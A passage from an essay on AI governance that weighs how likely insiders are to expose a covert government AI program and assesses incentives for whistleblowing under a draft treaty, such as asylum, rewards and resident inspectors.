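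The data are a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that came to light, which makes exposure look more likely than it is. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, published their work in medical journals. Grimes also counted everyone at each institution instead of only the people who knew, which lowers the estimate. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, the estimated chance of a leak per person would be 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledged both biases and thought his estimate was still too low for most conspiracies, but nobody can check this without data on secrets that lasted.

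Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who argued that the people who exposed these scandals were not conspirators. Hagen replies that they did work inside the institutions. This suggests that the useful witness to a covert AI program may be someone outside the core team, such as a technician who notices that a data center is using far more power than its official purpose requires.

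A leak may also fail to stop the program. Hagen points out that people often disbelieve leaks, and cites the philosopher David Coady's argument that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. If a program finishes building its AI in two years, a leak in the third year is too late to prevent the AI from being built.

### Measures that could change the odds

Proposals to encourage disclosure work on different premises, and the evidence for them varies.

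| Measure | Premise it could strengthen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Official outside recipient | A recipient exists | Indirect: specific channels go with more reporting at work |
| Asylum for insiders and their families | Some accept the cost | Indirect but fairly good: workers complained more when dismissal cost them less |
| Payment for information | Some accept the cost | Good for fraud, where larger rewards brought somewhat more lawsuits |
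| Treaty duty to report | Some judge it wrong and feel responsible | Mixed, and mostly from hypothetical cases |
| Designated safety roles | Enough people know, and some feel responsible | Mixed: people in such roles often fare better after reporting but still depend on their employer |
| Inspections that quickly follow up tips | Some expect a report to work | Indirect: news of enforcement increased safety tips for a few months |

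An outside recipient seems essential, because the other measures do little for an insider who can't safely contact anyone. Wasil and colleagues warn that a government might physically or digitally block its employees from contacting inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, with every visit lasting the same amount of time so that a whistleblower's wouldn't stand out.

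This could work well at a company that inspectors know about, but a government wouldn't send inspectors the staff of a program it denies having. Inspectors would have to notice that leading researchers were missing from the list of visitors, perhaps by comparing the list with the names on published papers. The draft treaty's commentary also suggests monitoring where researchers in sensitive fields work.

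Asylum could protect whistleblowers from harm that employment law can't prevent. Scher and colleagues propose that countries offer them and their families asylum, travel documents, and safe transit. A 1949 American law allowed up to 100 defectors a year, plus their immediate families, to settle in the United States, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. These laws are precedents for such an offer, but they don't show how many people disclosed secrets because of it. Asylum helps only those who can leave the country, and a program's leaders could keep staff or their relatives from traveling.

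The draft treaty would also ban retaliation and cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, but a government already breaking the treaty may ignore that ban. Ordinary employment law has a similar limit. The proposed US protections for AI workers would bar contracts that force disputes into private arbitration, which Sayidali and colleagues praise, but the right to sue in open court is of little use to someone whose workplace is secret.

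Payment could attract insiders who wouldn't act on principle alone. The usual model is the American program for financial fraud, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A covert AI program might produce no fine to share, so treaty members would need a separate fund. Scher and colleagues warn that such payments might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". That impression could make the treaty harder to agree on and discourage insiders who want to see themselves as loyal.

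A duty to report might help someone who is unsure whether reporting is her responsibility. Scher suggests that leaders publicly tell staff to report violations, including those a superior ordered, and cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA's director told employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order could work against a rogue unit, but it is less likely to work if the leader who gives it also approved the secret program, because staff would know it wasn't sincere.

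Designated safety staff would be more useful if they answered to inspectors instead of the program's managers. Scher proposes placing full-time outside auditors in high-risk organizations, much as the United States has stationed resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Another option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no banned research is under way, so that each would have to lie personally to hide a violation. But Scher thinks this would fail against a highly competent adversary, and a government could choose five people who know nothing about the program.
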